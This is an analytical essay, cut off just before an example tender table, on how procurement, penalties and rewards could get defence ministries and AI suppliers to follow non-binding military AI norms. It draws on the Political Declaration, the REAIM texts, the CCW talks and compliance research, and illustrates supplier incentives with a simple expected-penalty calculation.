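# Incentives for companies and armed forces to follow agreed norms on military AI

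## The agreed norms, and what following them means

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to plan, prepare or conduct operations. It includes software that sorts intelligence or suggests targets to a staff officer, as well as autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human action once someone has switched them on. Since 2020, governments and alliances have adopted principles for using such systems responsibly. Most of these principles are not legally binding, and few have any means of enforcement, so whether companies and armed forces follow them depends a good deal on what they stand to gain or lose.

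Armed forces already use some of this technology. Task Force 59, a unit of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, patrols Middle Eastern waters with crewless vessels and AI, according to Defense.info's *The U.S. Department of Defense and AI*. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that armies are using new AI tools in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The main worry is error. Military AI could mistake civilians for lawful targets, according to a law-journal note, *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon wants to go further. Defense One (2026) reported a project to bring agentic AI, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, into battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

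A defence ministry writes the policy for military AI systems and holds the budget. An armed service, such as a navy, says what it needs, trains the crews and uses the systems in operations. A prime contractor holds the main contract and builds other firms' products into its own. A defence start-up may sell a single drone or software package, either to the ministry or to the prime contractor. General AI developers make models mainly for civilian customers, but they have entered this market quickly. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

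### The texts and who backs them

The United States presented the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The declaration contains ten measures (A to J). States should have their armed forces adopt the principles (A), take legal steps such as legal reviews (B), put senior officials in charge of high-consequence systems (C) and minimise unintended bias (D). Personnel should exercise "appropriate care" (E) and have enough training to understand a system's limits (G). Systems should have documentation that defence staff can audit (F), explicit and well-defined uses (H), rigorous testing over their whole life cycle (I), and safeguards such as the ability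 to switch them off (J). Endorsing states also undertake to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures.

Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, go through the Declaration paragraph by paragraph. Both advise the Pentagon, and Steene helped to develop the Declaration. They acknowledge that it is not binding, that it adds no obligation under international law, and that measure F does not require a state to make anything auditable by people outside its own defence establishment. They also read "military AI capabilities" broadly enough to include payroll and recruitment software, so an endorsing state could report progress that has little to do with the use of force.

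A second set of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in The Hague in 2023. About sixty countries backed the Call to Action there, and about as many backed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024. Support fell in February 2026, when only 35 of the 85 states present in A Coruña, Spain, signed the new text (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters). The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign, at a time of military rivalry and strained transatlantic relations.

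That third text, the REAIM *Pathways to Action*, is more specific than the Declaration in places, covering test requirements in procurement, audit trails, incident reporting and clear chains of command. But the signatories only "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do these things, and several items begin with "consider" or "encourage".

NATO set out its own principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy, and some countries have national lists. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020 (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). Drafters reuse wording from one document in another. For example, Steene and Jenks trace measure D of the Declaration, on bias, to the Pentagon's "Equitable" principle and note that NATO's version closely resembles it.

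National principles have more effect than international ones because a minister can order staff to follow them, but a minister can also change them at short notice. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared that the days of "equitable AI" were gone. Responsible AI at the department would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern it, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The speech did not amend the Declaration, but it discarded the idea behind one of the ten measures the United States had asked other states to endorse.

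### The binding floor

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies regardless of what a state has endorsed. Its rule of distinction allows forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires forces to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. Steene and Jenks point out that the fundamental principles are customary law and so bind all states, including those that have joined few treaties. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also check the legality of new weapons.

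States disagree about how much human involvement IHL requires. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consider human control and judgement implicit requirements of the law. The United States accepts them as useful guidance on how to comply but denies that they are legal requirements. An officer who deliberately orders an attack on civilians commits a war crime on either view. But an officer who approves a machine's choice of target too quickly, and turns out to be right, may have broken the law on the first view but not on the second.

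States have tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention has five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. In October, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Support looked broad, with 163 countries voting for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts a smaller number, 98, that would support, or at least consider, binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so a single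 objection can block a decision.

The convention's review conference ran from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, follows the drafting hour by hour. At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Treaty supporters had made the larger concession earlier in the night, when they gave up their demand that the instrument be a binding protocol, though the change of verb drew most of the attention.

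The conference gave an expert group a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing IHL already covers autonomous weapons. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the compromise. During the week of the conference, it had warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control. In practice, a ministry or supplier planning its next system is still covered by general IHL and a set of promises, as it was the week before.

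### Four things that look alike

Endorsing a norm is a public act by a government. Writing it into national rules is a job for the ministry's lawyers and purchasing staff, who turn the principle into a directive, a contract clause or a training course. Compliance means doing what the norm requires, such as running a test or training an operator. The norm's purpose is to produce good effects, such as fewer civilian deaths or accidents, but compliance may not produce them. People debating military AI in public easily confuse these four things, usually by treating a list of signatories as evidence of compliance.

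Another non-binding text, a declaration on explosive weapons, gives some idea of how wide the first gap can be. In February 2024 two monitoring groups surveyed the states that had endorsed it, and only 17 of 84 replied, according to INEW's *The Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons*. Almost all of the 17 had circulated the declaration and appointed a contact person, but they reported few activities that bore directly on its commitments. States that did not reply may still have acted, but those that did reply were probably the keener ones, which makes the result less encouraging still. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) use the term "norm signalling" for when a state makes a show of following a norm, to gain reputation or a place in the discussions, without changing its behaviour.

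The evidence on military AI so far is mostly about writing rules. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations held in 2025, at which states reported drafting, reviewing or applying national AI strategies and defence frameworks. These steps go further than endorsing norms, but the states are describing their own conduct, and a written framework does not show whether anyone in a brigade headquarters follows it.

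A state can also comply with a norm it never endorsed. The United States did not sign at A Coruña, but Steene and Jenks cite the senior-level reviews under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, as an example of what measure C of the Declaration calls for. Counting signatures can therefore overstate compliance in some countries and understate it in others.

Compliance with the norms also doesn't guarantee good effects. An army might test its targeting software thoroughly, train every operator and keep perfect records, and still kill civilians in attacks that IHL permits, because proportionality allows some incidental harm. It might also attack more often, because the software finds more targets. An untested system, meanwhile, may do no damage for months through luck. Harm in war is hard to trace to one component of one system, so a buyer or regulator will usually have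 to base rewards and penalties on compliance, and find out separately whether compliance does any good.

### One principle, three possible offenders

Nearly every text contains some version of the principle that humans remain responsible. In 2019 the CCW's expert group agreed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The signatories at A Coruña affirmed that states and individuals, not algorithms, bear legal and ethical responsibility. The Pentagon wrote in 2020 that personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" while remaining responsible for AI, as reproduced in Mobility Engineering Technology's *DOD Plans for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also has commanders "remain responsible and accountable", but that sentence concerns civil liberties, such as limits on surveillance,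 not targeting.

Few people object to the principle, and an example helps show why. Suppose a decision-support system recommends a building as a target, an officer approves it, and the building turns out to be full of families.

The supplier's software did not show how confident its recommendation was and kept no record of the data behind it, so nobody can reconstruct the decision. This is a serious defect, but it is hard to call a breach, because the Declaration is addressed to states. In the Pathways, governments only invite industry to deal with problems of interface design, and a company can decline without breaching anything. If the ministry accepted a system that its own staff cannot audit, the state is responsible for the lapse under measure F. A supplier can breach the principle only after someone has turned it into a specification, such as a contract term requiring the system to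 log each recommendation with the name of the person who approved it.

If the officer skipped a feasible check, IHL already covers the case, and the AI norm adds little. The harder case is an officer who looked at the recommendation for twenty seconds after approving forty sound ones that morning. The danger here is automation bias, the habit of trusting the machine and agreeing by reflex. Under the Pathways, whether the officer took "appropriate" care depends on the operational context, the function, the operator's training and fatigue, and other factors, so two honest inspectors could disagree. They would agree much sooner about an officer who used the system in a role for which it had not passed its tests, or who had never taken the required training.

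A state would plainly violate the norm if it blamed the algorithm and closed the case, but a government is more likely to announce that the chain of command worked as intended and classify the rest. States are already responsible under international law for the conduct of their forces, so an AI norm would mainly add a duty to keep the evidence and investigate. The A Coruña text is weak on this point, saying only that states should "consider" measures such as digital forensics and after-action reviews.

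An incentive is a gain or loss that depends on whether an actor complies. If nobody can tell whether an actor has complied, no gain or loss can depend on it. If a purchasing officer offers extra points for "human responsibility", every bidder will truthfully claim it, and the points will go to the best-written bid. A penalty fails for the same reason, since the accused can always say that the level of care was appropriate. Sweijs and Romansky say a norm is more likely to take hold if states are willing to adopt it, others can verify compliance, and there is some way to enforce it. Vague wording helps with the first condition but damages the other two. Afina, who advised on the A Coruña text, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The diplomatic tensions of that winter also kept signatures down, so the fall from 60 to 35 cannot be attributed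 to more precise wording alone.

Definitions cause the same difficulty. The term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. Bruun and colleagues report that in the CCW talks, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, while most other states thought that selecting already includes identifying. Whether the definition includes "identify" could determine whether a future rule covers a manufacturer's product.

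Open-ended wording can work in law. IHL uses words like "excessive" and "feasible", and courts have convicted people under it. Steene and Jenks also rightly argue that testing should be more rigorous where failure would be worse, so a single fixed standard would suit nobody. But IHL's open-ended words have acquired content from courts, military manuals and decades of argument over cases, whereas no court or inspectorate interprets the AI principles. The principles need either tighter wording or somebody with the authority to decide what the loose wording means. A ministry can supply both for its own systems. Some of the ten measures give it a good start because defined uses, tests, training and documentation, unlike "appropriate care", leave records that an auditor can ask to see.

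### Where someone can step in

The opportunities to do this come at different stages of a system's life. Sweijs and Romansky want norms for the whole chain from production to employment in combat, and the tabletop exercise in Afina's consultations ran from design through procurement and use to after-action review. At each of these intervention points somebody can reward, require or stop something. For human responsibility the chain looks roughly like this:

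| Stage | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Armed service, ministry | Specify which decisions a person must take |
| Tender and contract | Purchasing staff | Score bids on record-keeping and make it a contract term |
| Design | Supplier | Build the logs and an interface that shows uncertainty |
| Test and legal review | Testers, military lawyers | Reject the system or limit its permitted uses |
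| Fielding | Senior officials | Hold back release until crews have trained |
| Use | Commanders, operators | Approve, refuse or switch off |
| After-action review | Investigators, ministry | Trace a decision to a person and act on the result |

General AI models fit this order badly. The developer has usually designed the model before any ministry writes a requirement, and may want to alter it long after testing ends. However, the White House memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a system on which American forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that wants to influence how US forces use its model therefore has to do so before delivery.

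## Why organisations obey rules, and how military AI differs

The effect of a reward or penalty at any of these stages depends on why the organisation would otherwise break the rule. Suppose a supplier delivers targeting software without the tests its contract calls for. Its managers may have worked out that skipping them was cheaper. They may have had no test range, or no clear idea what "rigorous" testing meant. Or the engineers may have seen the requirement as paperwork that made nobody safer. Researchers have an explanation of compliance for each case, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

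### Calculation, capacity and commitment

The idea that people break rules when they expect to gain from it comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected benefit than other uses of the same time and money. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker included tax evasion and other white-collar offences, so the model extends easily to companies. In the model, deterrence depends mainly on the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment, and Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction has more effect. But raising that chance requires spending on police, courts and equipment, so Becker looked for the level of enforcement that would minimise society's total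 loss, even if some offenders went unpunished. A defence ministry makes a similar choice when it decides how many testers and auditors to employ.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) concluded in *On Compliance* that states rarely violate treaties deliberately. When states fail to comply, they argued, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to carry out its promise, or the changes the treaty requires take time. Any government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not testing. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent is harder to keep, because the government has to change what power stations and drivers do, and that takes laws, inspectors, scientific judgement and money. Most of the military AI principles resemble the sulphur promise. A ministry that endorses testing over a system's whole life cycle needs realistic data, test ranges and people who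 know how to make software fail, and a small ministry may have none of them.

Some organisations follow a rule because they think they ought to. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, calls this normative motivation, which combines a sense of duty with a belief that the rule and the way officials apply it are legitimate. Much of the evidence comes from fieldwork, such as Braithwaite's observation of nursing-home inspections, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) draw on in *Responsive Regulation*. In some of the places he studied, the authorities never prosecuted anyone, yet profit-making homes frequently agreed to expensive changes, and managers gave reasons such as "because it is the law". People flatter themselves in interviews, and Ayres and Braithwaite admit that talk of responsibility often came to nothing. But the homes that spent the money would have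 faced almost no legal risk if they had refused, so fear of punishment can't easily explain their decision. Habit also encourages compliance, which matters for armed forces because they are very large bureaucracies. Chayes and Chayes point out that in a bureaucracy, following the rule is the normal course and anyone who proposes breaking it has to persuade the others.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask what a supplier would do if inspections stopped for a year. A supplier that tests only to avoid penalties would stop testing, while one committed to the rules would continue. A supplier without a test range would fail to comply with or without inspections, and fining it would not lead to any tests. Real organisations mix these motives and constraints. Ayres and Braithwaite found the same nursing-home manager caring, dictatorial and money-minded within a few days. Parker adds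 social motives, such as wanting the respect of peers, which a company may value for its own sake or for the orders it brings.

### Easy rules and high compliance

Chayes and Chayes attributed most breaches to confusion or lack of means, so they favoured clarifying the rules and helping those who were struggling. They regarded sanctions as costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful use. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign, and may comply with nearly all of them because they mostly sign ones that require little. They compared this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

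The three researchers proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries that would otherwise each charge 100 per cent tariffs agree to reduce them. Two rounds of retaliation would deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. A cut of more than about 37 per cent would not hold even if retaliation lasted for ever, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal.

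The arms-control record partly fits this argument. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. For example, the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, which cannot be explained by ambiguity in the text.

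This objection has good replies. Chayes and Chayes had already argued that a loose agreement may be the start of more serious attention to a problem, so a shallow treaty has not necessarily failed. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some later treaties, such as the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, though they suspect that the decline of the Soviet Union largely explains those cuts. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Their objection shows that a high compliance rate cannot prove penalties unnecessary, but it does not prove that penalties work. The absence of written penalties is also weak evidence either way, because states may still expect retaliation or, as Dai has explored, domestic pressure.

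The objection is fairly strong for military AI. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's senior-level reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of what the Political Declaration requires. Those reviews began about a decade before the Declaration, so the United States can comply with that measure without doing anything new. The same measure could require major changes in a country with no such procedure and no trained reviewers, but a count of compliant states would treat both countries alike.

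Experience with voluntary norms in other fields is not encouraging. Four years after the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad, researchers asked officials and other informants in four rich countries about its effects. Most reported no significant policy change as a direct result, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*. People's accounts of what caused a policy are rough evidence, but the answers closely matched those from a survey eleven months after adoption. Binding treaties also have a mixed record. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance often missed their aims, and that negotiators could improve them mainly through their enforcement provisions.

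The most useful case for a defence ministry is probably oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port. Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive, because ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. The rule became easier to check at the same time as ports gained the power to stop ships, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Still, the case suggests that a ministry will get better compliance by requiring a log in the software than by asking operators to take "appropriate care".

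### From persuasion to penalties

A regulator rarely knows in advance whether a firm is dishonest, incompetent or conscientious. Ayres and Braithwaite designed responsive regulation for this situation. The regulator begins with persuasion and moves to penalties only if persuasion fails. They picture the options as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, where inspectors talk to firms. The higher levels are, in order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and its permanent loss. If a firm starts complying, the regulator moves back down the pyramid and treats it as cooperative again. The approach borrows from tit-for-tat, a game theory strategy of cooperating first, retaliating when the other side cheats and forgiving when it stops.

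The order matters because punishment can do damage. Managers who see themselves as responsible resent officials who treat them as crooks, and may begin to do only what the letter of the rule demands. Prosecution also takes up time that inspectors could spend inspecting. But firms can exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked in US price control during the Second World War and reckoned that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, as long as the threat to the 5 per cent was credible. These figures are one official's impressions, not measurements, but they illustrate why a regulator might punish a few firms mainly to keep the rest compliant.

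An enforcement pyramid also needs penalties between the mildest and the harshest. Some regulators can only withdraw a licence, for instance by taking a television station off the air. This is far too harsh for most offences, so firms know it will hardly ever happen, and a very severe law can end up very weakly enforced. A ministry has the same problem if its only remedy is to cancel a system that its troops already use. It could add remedies mild enough for suppliers to believe it would use them, such as a written deadline for repairs, withheld payments, a retest at the supplier's expense and a temporary limit on the system's use.

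Mascini notes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) that gradual escalation has proved hard to put into practice. Firms may drag out the talks because delay is cheaper than compliance, unless delay itself leads to tougher enforcement. Persuasion works badly in a one-off encounter, where a firm has no future relationship to protect. Regulators who spend years negotiating with the same companies may also start to see things their way, which is known as capture. In response, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a seat at the negotiations, and Parker describes how unions, banks, customers and the press can apply pressure where officials lack the power or staff to do so. Military AI also has such outsiders, but few of them have security clearance.

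### A supplier's sum

The calculating explanation can be written as an inequality. A supplier that cares only about money will pay for extra testing if

c < p·q·F + w·V

Here c is the cost of the tests, p is the chance that the buyer discovers they were not done, q is the chance that the buyer then acts on this, and F is the resulting penalty. w is how much the tests improve the supplier's chance of winning the contract, and V is the profit from winning it.

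A hypothetical supplier's tests would cost 3 million dollars. If it skips them, the buyer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and, having noticed, a 25 per cent chance of imposing a 20 million dollar penalty. The expected penalty is 2.5 million (0.5 × 0.25 × 20 million), which is less than the tests cost, so the supplier skips them. If the buyer also gives credit for testing when it compares bids, testing might raise the supplier's chance of winning by five percentage points. On a contract worth 40 million in profit, that adds 2 million in expected profit. The total benefit of testing is then 4.5 million, which is more than the tests cost, so the supplier runs them.

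With the penalties unchanged, an improvement of just over 1.25 percentage points in the contract term would have been enough. Without any credit in the bidding, the buyer would have to raise the chance of detection above 60 per cent, or the chance of acting on it above 30 per cent. These thresholds come from made-up numbers, but they show that a modest reward can be enough to make up the difference when a penalty alone is too weak.

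The calculation also shows why a huge penalty may achieve little. If p and q both fall to 0.1, the expected penalty drops to 0.2 million, and the supplier stops testing even with the 2 million from the bidding. Raising F tenfold, to 200 million, would make it resume testing if nothing else changed. But a buyer may well be reluctant to ruin a supplier it needs, and if q falls to 0.01 as a result, the expected penalty is 0.2 million again.

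The inequality leaves out whether a supplier is able to run the tests and how committed it is to running them. A supplier with no access to a test range cannot buy the tests at any price, and a committed supplier might run them at a loss. The inequality also omits the harm to anyone hit by the software, which affects the supplier's decision only if somebody penalises the supplier or refuses to buy from it.

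### Is military AI a special case?

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026) argues that the pressures that slow and discipline civilian AI are weak in armed forces, and sometimes reversed. Sullivan teaches law at West Point, the US Army's academy, and writes in a personal capacity. The title is a response to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, but treat the military as an exception. Sullivan gives three reasons: armed forces are racing their rivals, other people are harmed by their mistakes, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking what they do.

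The race raises c because testing takes time. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and puts funding at risk for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. If delay cost the hypothetical supplier another 2 million, its tests would cost 5 million in total and would no longer be worth running, even with the credit in the bidding.

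The rest of the argument has four premises: the buyer is also the regulator and the user; secrecy lowers p; dependence on the supplier lowers q; and the harm falls on outsiders rather than on either party to the contract. If all four are true, a supplier that acts only on calculation has little reason to test beyond what wins the contract. Civil aviation and nuclear power are good comparisons because both use dangerous, complicated technology and have fairly strong safety rules.

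**The buyer is also the regulator and the user.** A defence ministry typically writes the requirement, accepts the product, reviews its legality, uses it and investigates when something goes wrong. Aviation divides these jobs among different bodies, though not completely. A public authority must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, but the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In nuclear power, a single US commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress voted to split it in 1974.

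The US nuclear weapons plants, which the Department of Energy both owned and oversaw, are a closer match. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the department's funding for environmental, health and safety programmes fell from $61 million in 1981 to $39 million in 1985. After a scandal, much of it about the weapons plants, funding rose to $90 million in 1989. This case fits the premise well, although the later increase shows that public pressure can influence even a secretive agency that oversees itself.

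**Secrecy lowers the chance of detection.** Sullivan points to classified annexes in the Pentagon's strategy and to legal doctrines that let the US government withhold evidence from courts. The armed forces themselves often do not know what happened. Military researchers attributed about half of the civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, and found that people tended to see what they expected. After an airliner crash, by contrast, investigators recover the flight recorders and normally publish a report.

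But nuclear plants also keep many details secret from the public, and the US regulator still stations its own inspectors at every operating plant. Secrecy need not lower p, the chance in the inequality that the buyer finds out, because a ministry can give its testers whatever clearance they need. Secrecy protects the ministry more than the supplier, because it keeps out people who might notice that the ministry has stopped checking.

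Chayes and Chayes write that in the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaching the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so it set up a special legal unit in the Pentagon to review each test. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer ever saw them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same arrangement from Moscow.

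**Dependence on a supplier makes action against it less likely.** On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the AI developer Anthropic a national security risk because of limits the company had placed on military use of its model, Claude. Sullivan notes that US forces reportedly used Claude less than a day later, as they began operations in Iran. The dispute was over the company's own restrictions, not a failure to meet a safety norm, but the episode suggests that a product is hard to drop in the middle of an operation.

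Civil regulators also oversee companies that their countries depend on. Two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, yet authorities everywhere grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, though the United States did so after China and the European Union. In October 2016, with winter approaching, the French nuclear regulator ordered the largely state-owned utility EDF to take five reactors offline for early safety checks, even though France got about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. The officials who gave these orders did not have to fly the planes or run the grid. Dependence probably weakens enforcement most when the body that must order a halt also needs the product immediately, as a ministry at war does.

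**The harm falls on outsiders.** *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. Airline passengers are customers, so an airline that has a crash loses business as well as an aircraft. Passengers cannot evaluate aviation software, as the paper notes, but they can read about accidents and book with another airline, whereas a civilian living near a military target has no such choice.

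Sullivan takes Gaza as the main example. With AI tools, Israeli forces went from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. The tools' accuracy is unknown and disputed. But even if every target was lawful, the law requires expected civilian harm to be weighed separately for each strike, so more targets can mean many more civilian deaths without any single strike breaking the law.

Soldiers suffer when their equipment fails, so an army has strong reasons of its own to check that a drone flies, hits what it aims at and does not attack its own side. It has weaker reasons to pay for finding out how often the software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, because that harm falls on outsiders. Lawmakers can deal with such harm if they choose to. People living near a nuclear reactor are outsiders too, and many countries make the operator liable for accidents, usually up to a limit, and require it to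 carry insurance.

Of the four differences, the buyer's triple role and the harm to outsiders best distinguish military AI from civil industries. Secrecy and dependence on their own do less to weaken the incentive to obey rules, since civil regulators manage to inspect secret sites and stop essential machines.

The main counter-argument is that a dominant buyer has unusual leverage. A defence ministry can demand the source code, which airline passengers cannot, and it can also run its own tests, refuse payment and write the specification for the next system. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, list procurement alongside insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as ways to make responsible AI profitable, and argue that such mechanisms have incentives and enforcement built in. A small drone maker with one government customer has to meet that customer's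 test requirement to stay in business. The ministry can set w in the inequality almost at will.

How far this works depends on the supplier. A general AI developer that earns most of its money from civilian customers can give up a military contract, which may be a small part of its business. A prime contractor may have no other customer, but if it also has no rival bidder, w is close to zero. Buying from several companies helps. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan counts this as a sign that the military can afford to waste money, but having four suppliers also makes it easier to penalise one of them.

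Buyers can also use their leverage for whatever they want. In February 2026 the Pentagon put pressure on a supplier that wanted more limits on military use. A ministry that wants thorough testing can get it from most of its suppliers, but if it prefers faster delivery, the supplier has little reason to object. The ministry will then face consequences only if a parliament, a court, an ally or its own officers impose them.

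## Purchasing rules and contracts

Procurement is the process by which a defence ministry decides what it needs, picks a supplier and holds that supplier to a contract. The ministry can use it as an incentive by making payment depend on compliance, and can set the terms without waiting for a treaty or a new law. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that discussion of responsible military AI has concentrated on how armed forces use it, with little attention to how they buy it. Yet purchasing decisions often determine how much of a system's workings an operator can see, what training comes with it and who may upgrade it.

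### From need to review

The study divides procurement into six phases. Suppose an army wants software that finds military vehicles in drone footage.

The first phase is the assessment of need. Under the Political Declaration, systems should have explicit, well-defined uses. The ministry can apply that principle here by answering in writing why the army needs the software, whether more analysts would do the job, and whether its troops could realistically use the software within the law. If the answers are poor, the ministry can stop before it has spent much.

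In the second phase, the ministry writes the specification. Goussac and Boulanin want requirements to be "explicit, testable and contractable" before any supplier bids, because safeguards are hard to add afterwards. The ministry might turn "rigorous testing" into a limit on how often the software labels a civilian lorry as a military one, measured on footage that the ministry has chosen, shot at both noon and dusk. It could turn "auditable" into a requirement to log every detection and the model version that made it.

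The ministry then explores the market and invites tenders. It can ask each bidder for test results and known failures, and say in advance how much these will count. A supplier that learns this early enough can still change its design. In the fourth phase, evaluation and selection, the ministry gives bids points for meeting the norm or rejects those that do not meet it.

The fifth phase covers the contract and its delivery. The contract turns the norm into a duty by specifying what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who bears the risk if the software fails. It can also require the supplier to hand over the documents military lawyers need for a weapons review. In the last phase the ministry reviews the purchase. If it records which promises the supplier kept and consults that record at the next tender, the supplier has a reason to comply even after the final payment. With software these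 phases overlap and repeat, so a ministry may be reviewing one version while it specifies the next.

Goussac and Boulanin think this is a good time to act because many ministries are already changing their purchasing rules to get AI faster. Some now talk to suppliers much earlier, which can reveal whether the army needs the product at all but can also let industry write the requirement. Others field a basic version and improve it in stages. This creates more points at which a named official must decide whether to continue, but it can leave nobody clearly answerable for the whole. Ministries are also trying new ways to gain assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that a system is lawful, safe and reliable. Goussac and Boulanin insist that ministries need staff or outside evaluators who can check suppliers' claims.

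The study recommends that purchasing rules refer explicitly to a state's commitments on military AI, that governments put procurement on the agenda of their international talks, and that ministries publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test protocols. Publishing these expectations would probably help small suppliers most, since they can least afford to redesign a product for a requirement that first comes up in negotiation. The recommendations are based on public documents, a closed workshop and interviews, and the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for the project. The study explains how purchasing rules could apply a norm to suppliers, but does not measure whether suppliers behave better under such rules.

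### Thresholds and points

A ministry can put a norm into a tender as a pass-or-fail requirement or as a weighted criterion. It rejects any bid that fails a requirement, however low the price. Under a weighted criterion, bids earn points for how well they meet the norm, so a bidder can make up for weak assurance with a low price.

In the following invented tender, the ministry scores two bids out of 100 on price, performance and assurance, and then adds up the scores using one of two sets of weights:

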